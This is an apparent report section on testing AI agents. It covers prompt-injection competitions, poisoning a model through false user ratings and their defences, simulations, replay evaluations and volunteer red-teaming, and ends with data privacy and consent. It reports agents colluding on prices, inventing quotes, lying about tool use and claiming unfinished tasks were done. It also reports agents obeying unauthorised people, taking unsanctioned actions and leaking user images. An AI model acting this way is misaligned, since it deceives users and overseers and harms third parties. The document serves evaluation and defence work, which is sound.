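The 2025 organisers measured success per session, which can include several attempts. Attacks succeeded in 12.7% of sessions. The rate was 5.7% when participants attacked through the chat and 27.1% when they hid the attack in outside material. Participants made every model break its rules in every scenario, and more capable models weren't consistently safer.

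Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, and models from the same company tended to have similar weaknesses. The organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks for a benchmark called ART and ran it on 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the competition. With one attempt per scenario, the models broke their rules 20% to 60% of the time, and with ten attempts most models came close to 100%. The organisers keep the benchmark private so that developers can't tune their models to it and criminals can't copy the attacks.

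In the later competition, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Companies have since released newer models, so these figures don't show how vulnerable current agents are. They also overstate the risk from a single attempt in real life, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to trigger. However, successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants weren't running out of weaknesses to find.

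These competitions also solve much of the labelling problem. In the later one, an attack generally had to leave no trace in the agent's final message. A real user who saw that message might give it a thumbs-up, and a company that trained on the rating would reward the agent for obeying the attacker. In 39 of the 41 scenarios, software checked what the agent had done, so the organisers could detect the harmful action even when the final message looked innocent.

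The organisers have to choose the scenarios in advance, though, and are unlikely to think of everything customers will try, such as a contract for onions. These competitions test what an agent does during an attack, but don't measure whether false ratings can change the model afterwards.

### Defences and their costs

One precaution is to count only a few ratings from each person on any one subject. If three people had cast the 60 false votes, a limit of one vote each would leave the right answer ahead by 36 to 7. The limit would not help if 60 people had cast one false vote each. The case for this limit is based only on arithmetic, because neither Ju and colleagues nor Hillel and colleagues tested one.

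A company can also give less weight to users with a poor record. When Ju and colleagues combined this with filtering individual examples, errors in SafetyMix fell from 31% to 12%, but user filtering helped much less with BlenderBot 3's real ratings. It also works poorly against someone who rates 95 answers honestly and lies about five, because that person may have a better record than many careless but honest users.

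Delaying updates helps only if a company uses the time to inspect the data, for example to notice that dozens of new accounts have rated the same obscure answer. Hillel and colleagues collected all the ratings before training, and the attack still worked. Delay is also a problem for a company like Cursor, whose five-hour loop depends on recent feedback to keep its data on-policy.

Tests before release need to cover the subjects that false ratings may have affected. The false ratings in *LLM Hypnosis* hardly changed Zephyr's score on a general knowledge test, so a company relying on such a test would have released the corrupted model. It could instead look for subjects with an unusual rise in ratings and compare the old and new models' answers on them. Someone would still have to check which answers were right without using the ratings.

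Keeping hostile sessions only for evaluation is the safest way to use them, because a false rating can't change the model's weights. The company has to decide for itself what the agent should have done, and keep those sessions out of training so the test stays fair. It also needs to add new attacks regularly. Dziemian and colleagues warn that fixed security tests soon become outdated, and they aim to update theirs every quarter through further competitions.

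Strict filtering removes useful data even when nobody is trying to cheat. When SafetyMix contained only honest users, most filters raised the error rate from 4% to 5% or 6%. Filters that flag disagreement with other users may also remove the people a company most needs to hear from. For example, if most users believe a myth about a medicine, a pharmacist who marks the popular answer wrong will look like a troll.

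Even hostile users can give useful ratings. About a fifth of BlenderBot 3's ratings came from adversarial conversations. In those conversations, paid raters approved of 80.9% of the messages that users had liked, 76.6% of those that users hadn't rated, and 35.6% of those that users had marked off topic. Discarding all these ratings would lose many correct complaints.

A filter for bad-faith users can be more selective by treating praise and criticism differently. When Xu and colleagues trained the full-sized BlenderBot 3x, the successor to BlenderBot 3, they discarded positive examples from users who had sent unsafe messages but did not apply this rule to negative ones. Paid raters judged 94.4% of the new model's replies good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. The researchers also changed several other things, and this test used only safe conversations, so it doesn't show how much the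 rule contributed.

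## Can simulations, replayed conversations and volunteers replace live trials?

A company can learn a lot about an agent before strangers have to deal with it. It can simulate the customers, have a new model continue old conversations, search the logs of a model it has already released, or ask volunteers to go first. Each method keeps part of a live trial and leaves something out:

| Method | What is real | What is missing |
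|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The agent | The people, and any consequences for them |
| Replay evaluation | The user's messages up to a chosen point | The user's reaction to the new model |
| Aggregate analysis of logs | The people, the agent and their whole conversation | Evidence about a model that isn't out yet |
| Volunteers and limited pilots | The people, the agent and often its tools | People who didn't choose to take part |

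### A vending machine without people

Andon Labs built a simulation before it ran the shop in Anthropic's office. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The agent had to find wholesalers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the takings. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, and the score was the agent's final cash plus the value of its unsold stock.

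The suppliers were partly real. When the agent wrote to a wholesaler that exists, GPT-4o composed the reply from information about that company on the web. The customers were only a formula. For each product, GPT-4o chose a normal price, a normal level of daily sales and an elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. A simple version is:

sales = normal sales × (1 + elasticity × (price − normal price) / normal price)

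Suppose a drink normally sells 10 cans a day at $2, with an elasticity of −1.5. Raising the price by 25%, to $2.50, cuts sales by 37.5%, to about 6 cans. The simulation also adjusts for the weather, the day of the week and the variety of stock, then adds some random noise. Its customers can only choose whether to buy a drink, so they can't ask for a tungsten cube or argue for a discount.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844. But the model's lowest result was $476, less than it started with. In its shortest run, it acted as if its orders had arrived when they hadn't, so it couldn't fill the machine. It announced that the business had closed, and when the daily fee kept coming, it tried to contact the FBI.

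That run looks a lot like the episode in the real shop when Claudius emailed Anthropic's security team. The simulation had already shown that an agent could spiral after a mistake, but not that customers could talk an agent out of its money. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Petersson says agents did worse in the real shop mainly because people could talk to them.

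Developers can repeat a simulation, though, which they can't do with a real shop. Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of the five runs, so anyone who had watched only one run would have had a 40% chance of seeing it fail.

Andon Labs has since added some of what it learned from real customers and suppliers to the simulation. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version lasts a full simulated year and includes suppliers that try to take advantage of the agent. Another version, Arena, makes several agents compete. Petersson's talk *Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that agents fixed prices together and invented rival quotes when bargaining, without being told to misbehave. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a more recent contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below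 it. Nobody lost real money, which is a good reason to look for this kind of misconduct in a simulation first.

The final balance alone would not have shown most of this. *AutoVend* (2026), which lists newer simulations of online shops and a supermarket, also says that the outcome of such tests explains little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

A language model, rather than a formula, can simulate the customers. These simulated customers can argue, change their minds and respond to whatever the new agent does, but they will mostly try the tricks that the model's instructions suggest.

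A test with simulated customers can also measure the wrong thing. After Andon Labs switched its Stockholm café from Gemini to GPT, a visitor who claimed 17,000 followers offered to promote the café in return for something free. GPT refused, but Petersson thought the offer might have been worth taking. A test that only measured whether the agent turned down people seeking free items would have counted the refusal as a success.

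### Models that notice the simulation

Cursor researcher Cassano has said that models can sometimes detect a fake environment, and told Sequoia Capital that they may then try tricks that earn more reward there.

Simulation makes both good and bad results harder to interpret. A model may cheat simulated customers, as Claude Fable 5 considered doing over a refund, or treat them well because it expects someone to check.

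Simulations are more realistic when they use system prompts, tools and code from real products. Anthropic measured realism by having a language model compare simulated transcripts with real ones and counting how often it picked the simulated one as real. If the two were indistinguishable, this would happen 50% of the time. Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated testing, initially scored 4.6% in scenarios about reward hacking. With the material from real products, it scored 32.8%. In scenarios with very high stakes or an implausible plot, the task itself became the main sign that the transcript was simulated, and more realistic prompts, tools and code couldn't fix that.

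### Continuing a real conversation

A replay evaluation avoids implausible tasks by starting from a request that somebody really made. OpenAI published an early version in December 2025 under the name "production evaluations", and a much larger study in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations with the old model. The study used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models, and software removed identifying details first.
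2. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it, including the old model's answer.
3. Have the new model write the next answer.
4. Run an automated audit that searches the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
5. Have a language model with fixed instructions check each answer for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as claiming to have finished a task that isn't finished. The share of answers with each kind is the forecast.
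6. After release, apply the same checks to the new model's real answers and compare the rates.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour and about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Its forecasts of misbehaviour rates were off by a median factor of 1.5, so if the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would have been 15 or about 6.7.

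Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better than others. These are rates per 100,000 answers:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, the previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
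| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast of a threefold increase in lying about tools would have been a very useful warning. The replay was less reliable for calculator hacking, which means using the browser to do a sum while presenting it as a web search. The forecast from the replay was that this behaviour would almost disappear, but it became three times as common.

On the study's overall measure, the replay predicted GPT-5.4's rates no better than assuming that nothing would change. Its forecast was closer to the real rate in 11 of the 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But a company learns which rates changed this much only after the release, so it can't use this result to decide which forecasts to trust.

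OpenAI also compared the replay with one of its usual tests, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before. In the 13 cases where a rate changed by a large amount, the replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12, and the usual test did so in 7. With small changes included, the replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16, a smaller lead.

OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered, but Williams and colleagues registered them twice. They registered one set before the release, improved their method afterwards and registered a new set in April, before looking at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two errors. Both corrections made the replay look less impressive, so there is little reason to suspect that they adjusted the results to make it look better.

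The replayed conversations rarely looked like tests. When asked to tell real use from evaluations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations. It labelled 99% to 100% of conventional tests as evaluations, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. The model mentioned an alignment test in its own reasoning in 0.007% of replays, compared with 26.8% of one set of tests for scheming.

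To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own period of use. These contained the requests users had actually made to it, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the way OpenAI ran the model in the test. That caused most of the biggest errors. Without it, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. OpenAI can probably fix much of this, but it can't know in advance what users will ask the next model.

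A replay also stops after one answer. The researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating further turns in early experiments, but those experiments used ChatGPT conversations. Katherine Long needed more than 140 messages to get Claudius to act as a Soviet vending machine. If a developer cut that conversation near the end, the transcript would already contain all the old model's concessions, while a cut near the beginning would test the new model only on a harmless first message.

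### Replaying an agent

Agents are harder to replay because their surroundings change. In the menu session, the agent opened a file and proposed an edit. By the time a developer replays the session, the programmer has changed that file. The new model might also open a different file or run a command that the old model never tried, and the log would contain no result for it. A developer can't safely connect an unreleased model to the customer's live systems, because it could do the damage that the test is meant to prevent.

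Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model invent the tool results. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent, and replaced GPT-5.4 with the then unreleased GPT-5.5. The model that played the tools had four aids:

- the original session, so that it could return the same result for the same command
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands that didn't need the network
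- a database of tool calls and results from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

Another model then had to tell the real ending of a session from a simulated one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulation had none of the aids and 49.5% when it had all four, close to the 50% expected if the two endings were indistinguishable.

This is an impressive result for coding, where a company can save an exact copy of most of what the agent works on. The researchers chose sessions for which they had the full code, which probably excluded some of the messier ones. The judge and the simulator both ran on GPT-5.4, so the judge may have missed errors that the simulator tends to make. It would be harder to apply this method to a shopkeeping agent, because read-only access can show what a supplier charges today but not how the supplier would answer a sixth email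 marked "EMERGENCY".

Andon Labs combines live trials with replays. It copies the history of one of its real businesses up to a chosen moment and continues from there in simulation. At its AI-run radio station, a listener had asked Gemini for a song strongly associated with Nazi marches, and Gemini had played it. That happened once, so it gave no idea of how often an agent would comply. Petersson replayed the request 25 times with each of several models. Grok 4.3 played the song over 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. (Zero out of 25 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.)

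Petersson says the copied history makes agents much less likely to suspect a simulation, especially in the first few turns. The advantage may fade as the simulated part of the conversation gets longer.

### Replays by outsiders

Replays normally require private logs, which outside evaluators don't have. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests the same method on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were still informative, though less accurate. In the main study, they were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data.

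The public conversations worked badly for agent-related failures, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background, where the raw errors were about 37 times as large as for other failures. WildChat's users were talking to chatbots that mostly had no tools. Sheahan and Carroll therefore want companies to help build public collections of agent sessions from people who have agreed to share them, and to check these against their own private data. SWE-chat already offers a similar collection for coding, although its volunteers are an unusual group.

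### Patterns in the logs

Aggregate analysis starts from the full record of conversations with a released product. Anthropic's Clio, described in December 2024, uses a language model to summarise each conversation without personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model titles each group and arranges the groups under broader headings. Staff can browse the groups without reading each conversation, and Clio leaves out very small groups to protect people's privacy.

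Clio revealed a network of automated accounts that were writing spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, so checks on individual conversations had missed the network. The accounts stood out only because so many of them used similar prompts.

Clio's minimum group size makes it much less useful for finding rare failures. If only one customer talks an agent into giving away a laptop, there may be no group for staff to see.

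OpenAI has language models search past conversations for moments when the user's mood gets worse, and then judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong. Conversations with these moments are roughly twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. If 1% of other conversations contained a violation, about 2% of the flagged ones would, and OpenAI would still have to sort through the remaining 98%. OpenAI doesn't train the model to improve the user's mood, which would give it an incentive to flatter people.

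This search can't find failures that users never notice, such as a false booking confirmation. It also finds problems only after they have affected someone. Its best use may be to supply conversations for the next replay.

### Volunteers in a closed setting

Volunteers can invent new requests, as customers do, without involving strangers in the trial. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues invited twenty AI researchers to try to break six agents over two weeks in February 2026. The agents ran on OpenClaw, each on its own virtual machine, with an email account, a chat server, persistent memory and permission to run commands. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

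One researcher, who wasn't the owner of an agent called Ash, gave it a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret. She later pressed Ash to delete the email about it, but Ash had no tool for deleting emails. It eventually offered to reset its whole email set-up, which it called the "nuclear" option. After she confirmed, Ash lost access to its mail. It hadn't properly checked that the secret was gone.

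The volunteers found at least ten serious security breaches. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, revealed sensitive information and passed unsafe practices to each other. Several reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. Some faults occurred without an attacker. When the researchers told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it kept answering messages it had already answered.

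Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, which takes only one clear example. They did not try to measure how often they happen. The agents had more freedom than OpenClaw's default settings allow, and the set-up went against OpenClaw's advice not to let untrusted people talk to an agent directly. Agents with more careful owners might fail much less. The testers were all AI researchers looking for failures, so they may also have missed mistakes that an ordinary person would make by accident.

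In August 2025, Anthropic recruited 1,000 paying subscribers for a pilot of its browser agent, Claude for Chrome. About three months later, it opened the agent to everyone on the same plan. Before the pilot, Anthropic had attacked the agent with 123 test cases, for example by hiding instructions in emails and web pages. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new defences and 11.2% with them. In one case, the agent followed instructions in a fake security message and deleted the user's emails without asking.

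Those figures are a good argument for a small pilot, since an agent that fell for about one attack in nine wasn't ready for all users. But they come from attacks Anthropic ran itself, not from the pilot's 1,000 subscribers, so they don't show what the pilot added.

### How many sessions a rare failure needs

Like small live trials, all these methods have trouble with rare failures, because it takes many sessions to catch one. Suppose an agent sends a payment to the wrong person in 1 of 10,000 sessions. A tester who runs 10,000 sessions has a 63% chance of seeing this at least once, and would need about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance.

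If 1,000 pilot users each complete three sessions and nothing goes wrong, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. The differences in scale between tests are large:

| Test | Independent trials | Failure rate with a 95% chance of appearing |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench, one model | 5 | 45% |
| Replayed song request, one model | 25 | 11% |
| Pilot with 3,000 sessions | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| WildChat replay, one model | 100,000 | 0.003% |

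Of the three methods, replayed conversations are the best for finding rare failures, but they can miss the rarest ones. OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure anything that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

The table's figures also hold only if someone notices every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the test needs twice as many sessions. In its audit for new kinds of misbehaviour, OpenAI assumed more cautiously that it would reliably notice a new kind only after it had appeared ten times.

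A company can find a rare failure in fewer sessions if it knows which kind of session to check. Suppose every wrong payment occurs in the 1% of sessions that involve payments. The failure rate is then 1 in 100 among those sessions, compared with 1 in 10,000 across all sessions, and about 300 payment sessions are enough for a 95% chance of seeing one. The company can multiply the rate it finds by 1% to estimate the rate across all sessions. Williams and colleagues propose this kind of weighted sampling for later versions. The method won't help with a failure that nobody suspects, or one that depends on an ability the old model didn't have.

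Live trials add variety because they involve real customers, but they are no better for counting failures. A shop with 3,000 conversations has the same statistical limits as a pilot with 3,000 sessions, and it costs more to run.

### When a realistic test becomes a live trial

Giving a test agent real internet access makes the test more realistic but can accidentally turn it into a live trial. In July 2026, agents that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing with internet access took unsanctioned actions that reached a real software maintainer. Read-only access and simulated tools would reduce this risk, but testers wouldn't learn how the outside world would have responded.

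Volunteers can fill part of that gap by playing suppliers or officials and answering the agent's emails, as Andon Labs' staff did for Claudius in its first month. Volunteers would be more patient than a real wholesaler, but they could still object, misunderstand or make a counter-offer.

These substitutes are weakest at predicting what people will ask for once an agent can do something new. Past records can mislead, as they did at the Stockholm café. When Andon Labs asked the café's agent to justify its opening hours, it said they were ideal because the café made no sales outside them, but the café had never been open at other times. A company that relies only on old conversations could make the same mistake, since users had no reason to ask the old model for things it couldn't do.

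A cautious company could therefore use simulations for dangerous situations, replays to compare models and measure common failures, and volunteers to find new failures. It would need a live trial mainly to learn how people respond when they weren't expecting to deal with an agent. Volunteers can't show this, because they know about the agent before they agree to take part.

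## Is a default setting consent, and does the data stay private?

People who volunteer for a pilot agree before they take part, but most people whose conversations help train ChatGPT or Claude have only left a setting switched on. Leaving a default setting on isn't consent under European law, although a company may have another legal ground for using the data. Whether the data stays private depends largely on how well the company removes identifying details, and OpenAI admits that its filter misses some.

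### The defaults

Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* describes the settings of the main chatbots in September 2026. Three of them compare as follows:

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on consumer chats | On by default | On by default | On by default |
| Setting that stops it | "Improve the model for everyone" | "Help improve our AI models" | "Keep Activity" |
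| Storage with the setting on | Until the user deletes the chat | Up to five years | 18 months by default (2025 figure) |
| Storage with the setting off | No change | 30 days | 72 hours |
| People read some chats to improve the model | Yes | Yes, if the setting is on | Yes, and Google keeps those chats for up to three years |

Microsoft's Copilot also trains on typed conversations by default, but not on voice conversations. X's default covers users' public posts as well as their chats with Grok. Engadget says Meta's US users can't opt out, while Scripps News describes an opt-out switch in Muse, Meta's new agent. The two reports may be about different products.

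For Business, Enterprise and Edu accounts, by contrast, OpenAI leaves training off unless an administrator turns it on. Cnews.cz also reports that OpenAI offers business customers a Zero Data Retention option, under which it stores no prompts or answers from their use of its API.

Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if the user opted in. In August 2025 it changed its terms and gave Free, Pro and Max users until 28 September to accept or decline. Having to answer a question is closer to consent than never noticing a switch in a menu, though less so if the switch in the question is already on. The answer also determines how long Anthropic keeps the chats, so a user can't agree to help train Claude and also have Anthropic delete their chats after a month.

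### The Stanford study

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), from Stanford University, is the most systematic comparison of these policies. It covers the chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. King, Klyman and colleagues started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened new accounts to find any other documents the company showed its users. They found 28 documents in total.

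The researchers coded the documents by hand to find out whether a company trains on chats, what other personal data it uses, and how a user can refuse. They drew their categories mainly from California's consumer privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's coding.

King and colleagues concluded that all six companies they studied appear to train on consumer chats by default. The evidence for Amazon is a notice in its chatbot, since its written policies don't mention AI training. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI seemed to keep chats indefinitely, and all six kept at least some, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. They also concluded that four of the six probably train on teenagers' chats, although Google does so only if the teenager opts in.

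The study's text and tables disagree in places, for example on whether Google offered a clear way to opt out, so its general findings are safer to rely on than any single entry. It also covers what companies write, which may differ from what they do. But OpenAI's *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code section 3111* lists information from users among the sources of its training data, which confirms the study's main point for that company.

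A user would have trouble finding all this out. For OpenAI alone, the researchers had to read six documents, and important details were often missing from the main policy. Stanford University's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations* reports that the team wants a federal privacy law, training only on the chats of people who opt in, and automatic removal of personal information.

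### The defence of defaults

The best argument for collecting chats by default is that an opt-in system would give companies a small, unrepresentative sample. Few people look through settings to donate their chats, and those who do are likely to be enthusiasts. A model trained on their conversations might serve everyone else worse. Many people who most need a chatbot that copes with vague or badly spelled requests never open the settings menu.

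A broad sample also helps to find harm. OpenAI had language models search millions of conversations, and some of the faults they found appeared to be imperceptible to users. A company that relied on user complaints would miss these faults.

Finally, opting out is easy. Engadget estimates that it takes about a minute per service and shouldn't affect personalisation, which has its own settings. If the burden on each user is tiny and the benefit to all of them is large, it seems reasonable to have the setting on by default.

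This is a good case for letting a company look for faults, but a weaker one for the other uses the setting allows. In ChatGPT, the same setting lets OpenAI train on chats, have outside contractors read them and store them in datasets that experimental agents can open. OpenAI could offer a separate setting for each use, and methods like Anthropic's Clio could do part of the safety work without anyone reading individual chats. Gemini users who opt out of training also give up having their history saved, because one setting controls both.

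### What users know

The defence also assumes that people who object will find the setting. Suppose 30% of users would refuse if the company asked them, but only half of those know that the setting exists. Then 15% of users opt out, and another 15% stay in though they would have refused. This second group makes up about 18% of the remaining users (15 out of 85). The company can't identify them, because its records look the same for someone who agrees and someone who has never heard of the setting.

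Human review is probably what users least expect. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. According to International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a contractor summarises what the user was trying to do, then criticises several possible answers and scores each from one to seven. This work is sensible because it teaches ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, which a thumbs-up from a flattered user can't do.

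One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. That is one worker's guess, but the conversations themselves are better evidence. In a number of them, users had asked ChatGPT to keep the contents secret, so they hadn't expected a stranger to read their messages.

Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users about human review. OpenAI didn't answer before publication, and afterwards pointed to a help page that mentions reviewing content to "improve model performance". King and colleagues had found human review in OpenAI's documents a year earlier, so OpenAI had disclosed it, but where few users would look. Google warns Gemini users more directly not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

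### What opting out leaves in place

For ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, opting out only affects future use. ChatGPT keeps chats it has already stored until the user deletes them, and Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* notes that OpenAI may already have copied an anonymised version into a training dataset by then. Muse is an exception, as Meta says its switch also applies to earlier interactions.

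No setting can undo training that has already happened. Each conversation used in training changes the model's weights slightly, and later training changes the same weights again, so there is no separate entry to erase. The reliable remedy is to go back to a version of the model from before the data was used and repeat the training without it, which is far too expensive to do for one person. The US Federal Trade Commission has gone further in a few cases. King and colleagues cite three companies that it ordered to delete both the personal data and the algorithms they had built with that data. None of the three was a large developer of language models.

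Feedback can also undo part of an opt-out. According to Scripps News, Google won't train on Gemini chats while the activity setting is off, unless the user submits feedback. A user who has opted out and then clicks thumbs-down to report a bad answer may therefore be allowing Google to train on that conversation.

A court can also override the company's promises. During OpenAI's lawsuit with the *New York Times*, a court ordered the company to keep consumer chats indefinitely, and people who had relied on its usual deletion rules had no say. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the order ended on 26 September 2025, but the newspaper still wanted a set of user data from the preceding months.

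### Other people's data

An agent that opens files, inboxes and screens also collects the words of third parties, who have no setting of their own to change.

Suppose a manager asks an agent to reorganise next week's shifts, and the agent reads an email in which an employee, Anna, explains that she needs Thursday off for chemotherapy. Even if the manager actively agreed to training rather than just leaving the setting on, Anna hasn't given permission, and she doesn't know that an agent has read her email. If the agent reads messages from 20 people that morning, the manager's setting applies to their data as well as the manager's own.

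ChatGPT's connection to Apple's Messages app raises the same problem. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI says ChatGPT opens messages only when the user's request requires them. This protects the user from unwanted snooping, but the friends who wrote the messages have no say. Fortune also quotes a critic who compares the arrangement to installing spyware. Encryption still protects a message in transit, but ChatGPT can then read it on the recipient's computer.

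King and colleagues point out that California's privacy law treats the contents of emails and text messages as sensitive personal information. A company could protect these messages by keeping content from connected services out of its training data, as Anthropic does with raw content from Google Drive. But the agent's own words need the same protection, because they can repeat what it read. If the agent reads Anna's email and tells her manager, "I moved Anna's Thursday shift because of her chemotherapy," the log still reveals her treatment after the email is removed.

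### One conversation through the filter

Companies try to solve these problems by removing whatever identifies a person, but they differ in how much they promise. Of the six companies in the Stanford study, only Microsoft described removing particular details, such as names and phone numbers, from chats before training. OpenAI has since said that a model called Privacy Filter masks personal details before contractors see a conversation.

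Take an invented example. Maria Keller gives ChatGPT her email address and asks for help with a letter to the only secondary school on her island. Her son has epilepsy, and his teacher, the island's former ferry captain, won't let him go swimming. The conversation might pass through these steps:

1. OpenAI removes Maria's username. The text still contains her name and email address.
2. Privacy Filter masks both. It may leave the school, the ferry captain and the epilepsy, since none of these is a name or an address. Anyone from the island could still identify the family.
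3. A contractor opens the conversation. Above it is a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include earlier uses and a rough location. If it mentions the island's region, the contractor has another clue.
4. The conversation enters a training dataset, where the remaining details can reach more people and more software.

OpenAI told Cox that the filter in the second step can miss "uncommon identifying information or content with personal significance in context", particularly in short conversations. The filter's documentation, which devtake quotes, recommends human review for medical, legal and financial text. That is sensible advice for a hospital, but it means somebody may have to read private details to check that the filter has removed them.

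Even a very good filter will leave some identifying details in a large dataset. Suppose it catches 98% of them and a conversation contains ten. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. In a million such conversations, roughly 180,000 would still contain identifying details.

*Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) describes contractors who saw real names and other personal details in the chats they reviewed. King and colleagues add that the reporters who interviewed the contractors identified at least one person from a chat.

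### Fifty-three images

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. The links weren't publicly listed, but the images were outside OpenAI's control. The Straits Times' *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, a Reuters report, explains that the agents had access to the images because OpenAI uses anonymised user data in training. The company found the leak while investigating its agents' earlier attack on Hugging Face.

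The anonymisation was supposed to remove metadata, names and contact details. Photographs are harder to anonymise because they may show a face, a front door or a medical letter. OpenAI declined to say whether the 53 images showed real people or came from an image generator, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the leak was. Most of the images were already offline when the leak was disclosed.

OpenAI said it couldn't notify the affected users. In a statement quoted in PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026), it explained that "our technical approach and privacy policy" prevented it from "reassociating" the images with the people who had supplied them. Good de-identification should prevent this, but it only partly works if a picture itself shows who someone is. A friend might recognise Maria in a leaked picture, while OpenAI has no way to warn her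 or to find her other pictures if she asks.

OpenAI said that each of these users had allowed it to train on their data, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI investighează „zeci” de cazuri*, which cites the BBC. Mills (2026) describes the same setting differently in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, writing that the users had not opted out. Mills's wording is more accurate, because "allowed" suggests a decision that some of them may never have made.

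Even users who chose to "improve the model for everyone" were hardly agreeing to let an agent with internet access handle their pictures. OpenAI itself called this an inappropriate use of the data, and said the leak happened before it introduced new safeguards for training. Its review was due to take months, so the count of 53 known cases might rise.

Business accounts were safer from this leak because their data stays out of training by default. But a training setting doesn't prevent leaks that happen while an agent is working. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a research non-profit, told Mills that an agent working for a business could plausibly reveal sensitive information while carrying out an ordinary instruction.

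### Consent and legitimate interest in Europe

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given, specific and informed, and the person must express it through a clear action. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. A setting that is on by default therefore can't establish consent by itself, however easy it is to turn off.

But the GDPR doesn't always require consent. A company may instead rely on a "legitimate interest" if it passes three tests. It must have a lawful purpose, such as making an agent more reliable. It must need the data for that purpose, so it should ask whether fewer conversations, or artificial ones, would be enough. And the interests of the people in the data must not outweigh the company's interest. That depends partly on what those people would reasonably expect.

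People have a right to object when a company uses their data on this ground. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. Meta offers people in the EU and the UK a form to object. In the US, no federal law guarantees a full right to opt out of AI training.

The choice of legal ground matters in Maria's case. OpenAI might argue that reading a sample of chats is necessary to reduce flattery, and that masking names limits the harm. Maria could reply that she had no reason to expect a contractor to read hers. Her son's epilepsy makes the argument harder for OpenAI, because the GDPR gives health data extra protection and a legitimate interest isn't enough to justify using it. Anna has the same right to object as anyone else, but she would first have to learn that her email was in a log.

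Organisations have a separate duty to inform people when they collect their data. In *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 judgment cited in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), the EU's Court of Justice held that this duty applies even if whoever receives the data later can't identify those people. On Constantin's reading, OpenAI can't justify failing to mention contractors by saying that they don't see usernames. This seems right, though the case was about a banking authority that sent comments to consultants, and a court would still have to decide whether OpenAI's help pages were clear enough.

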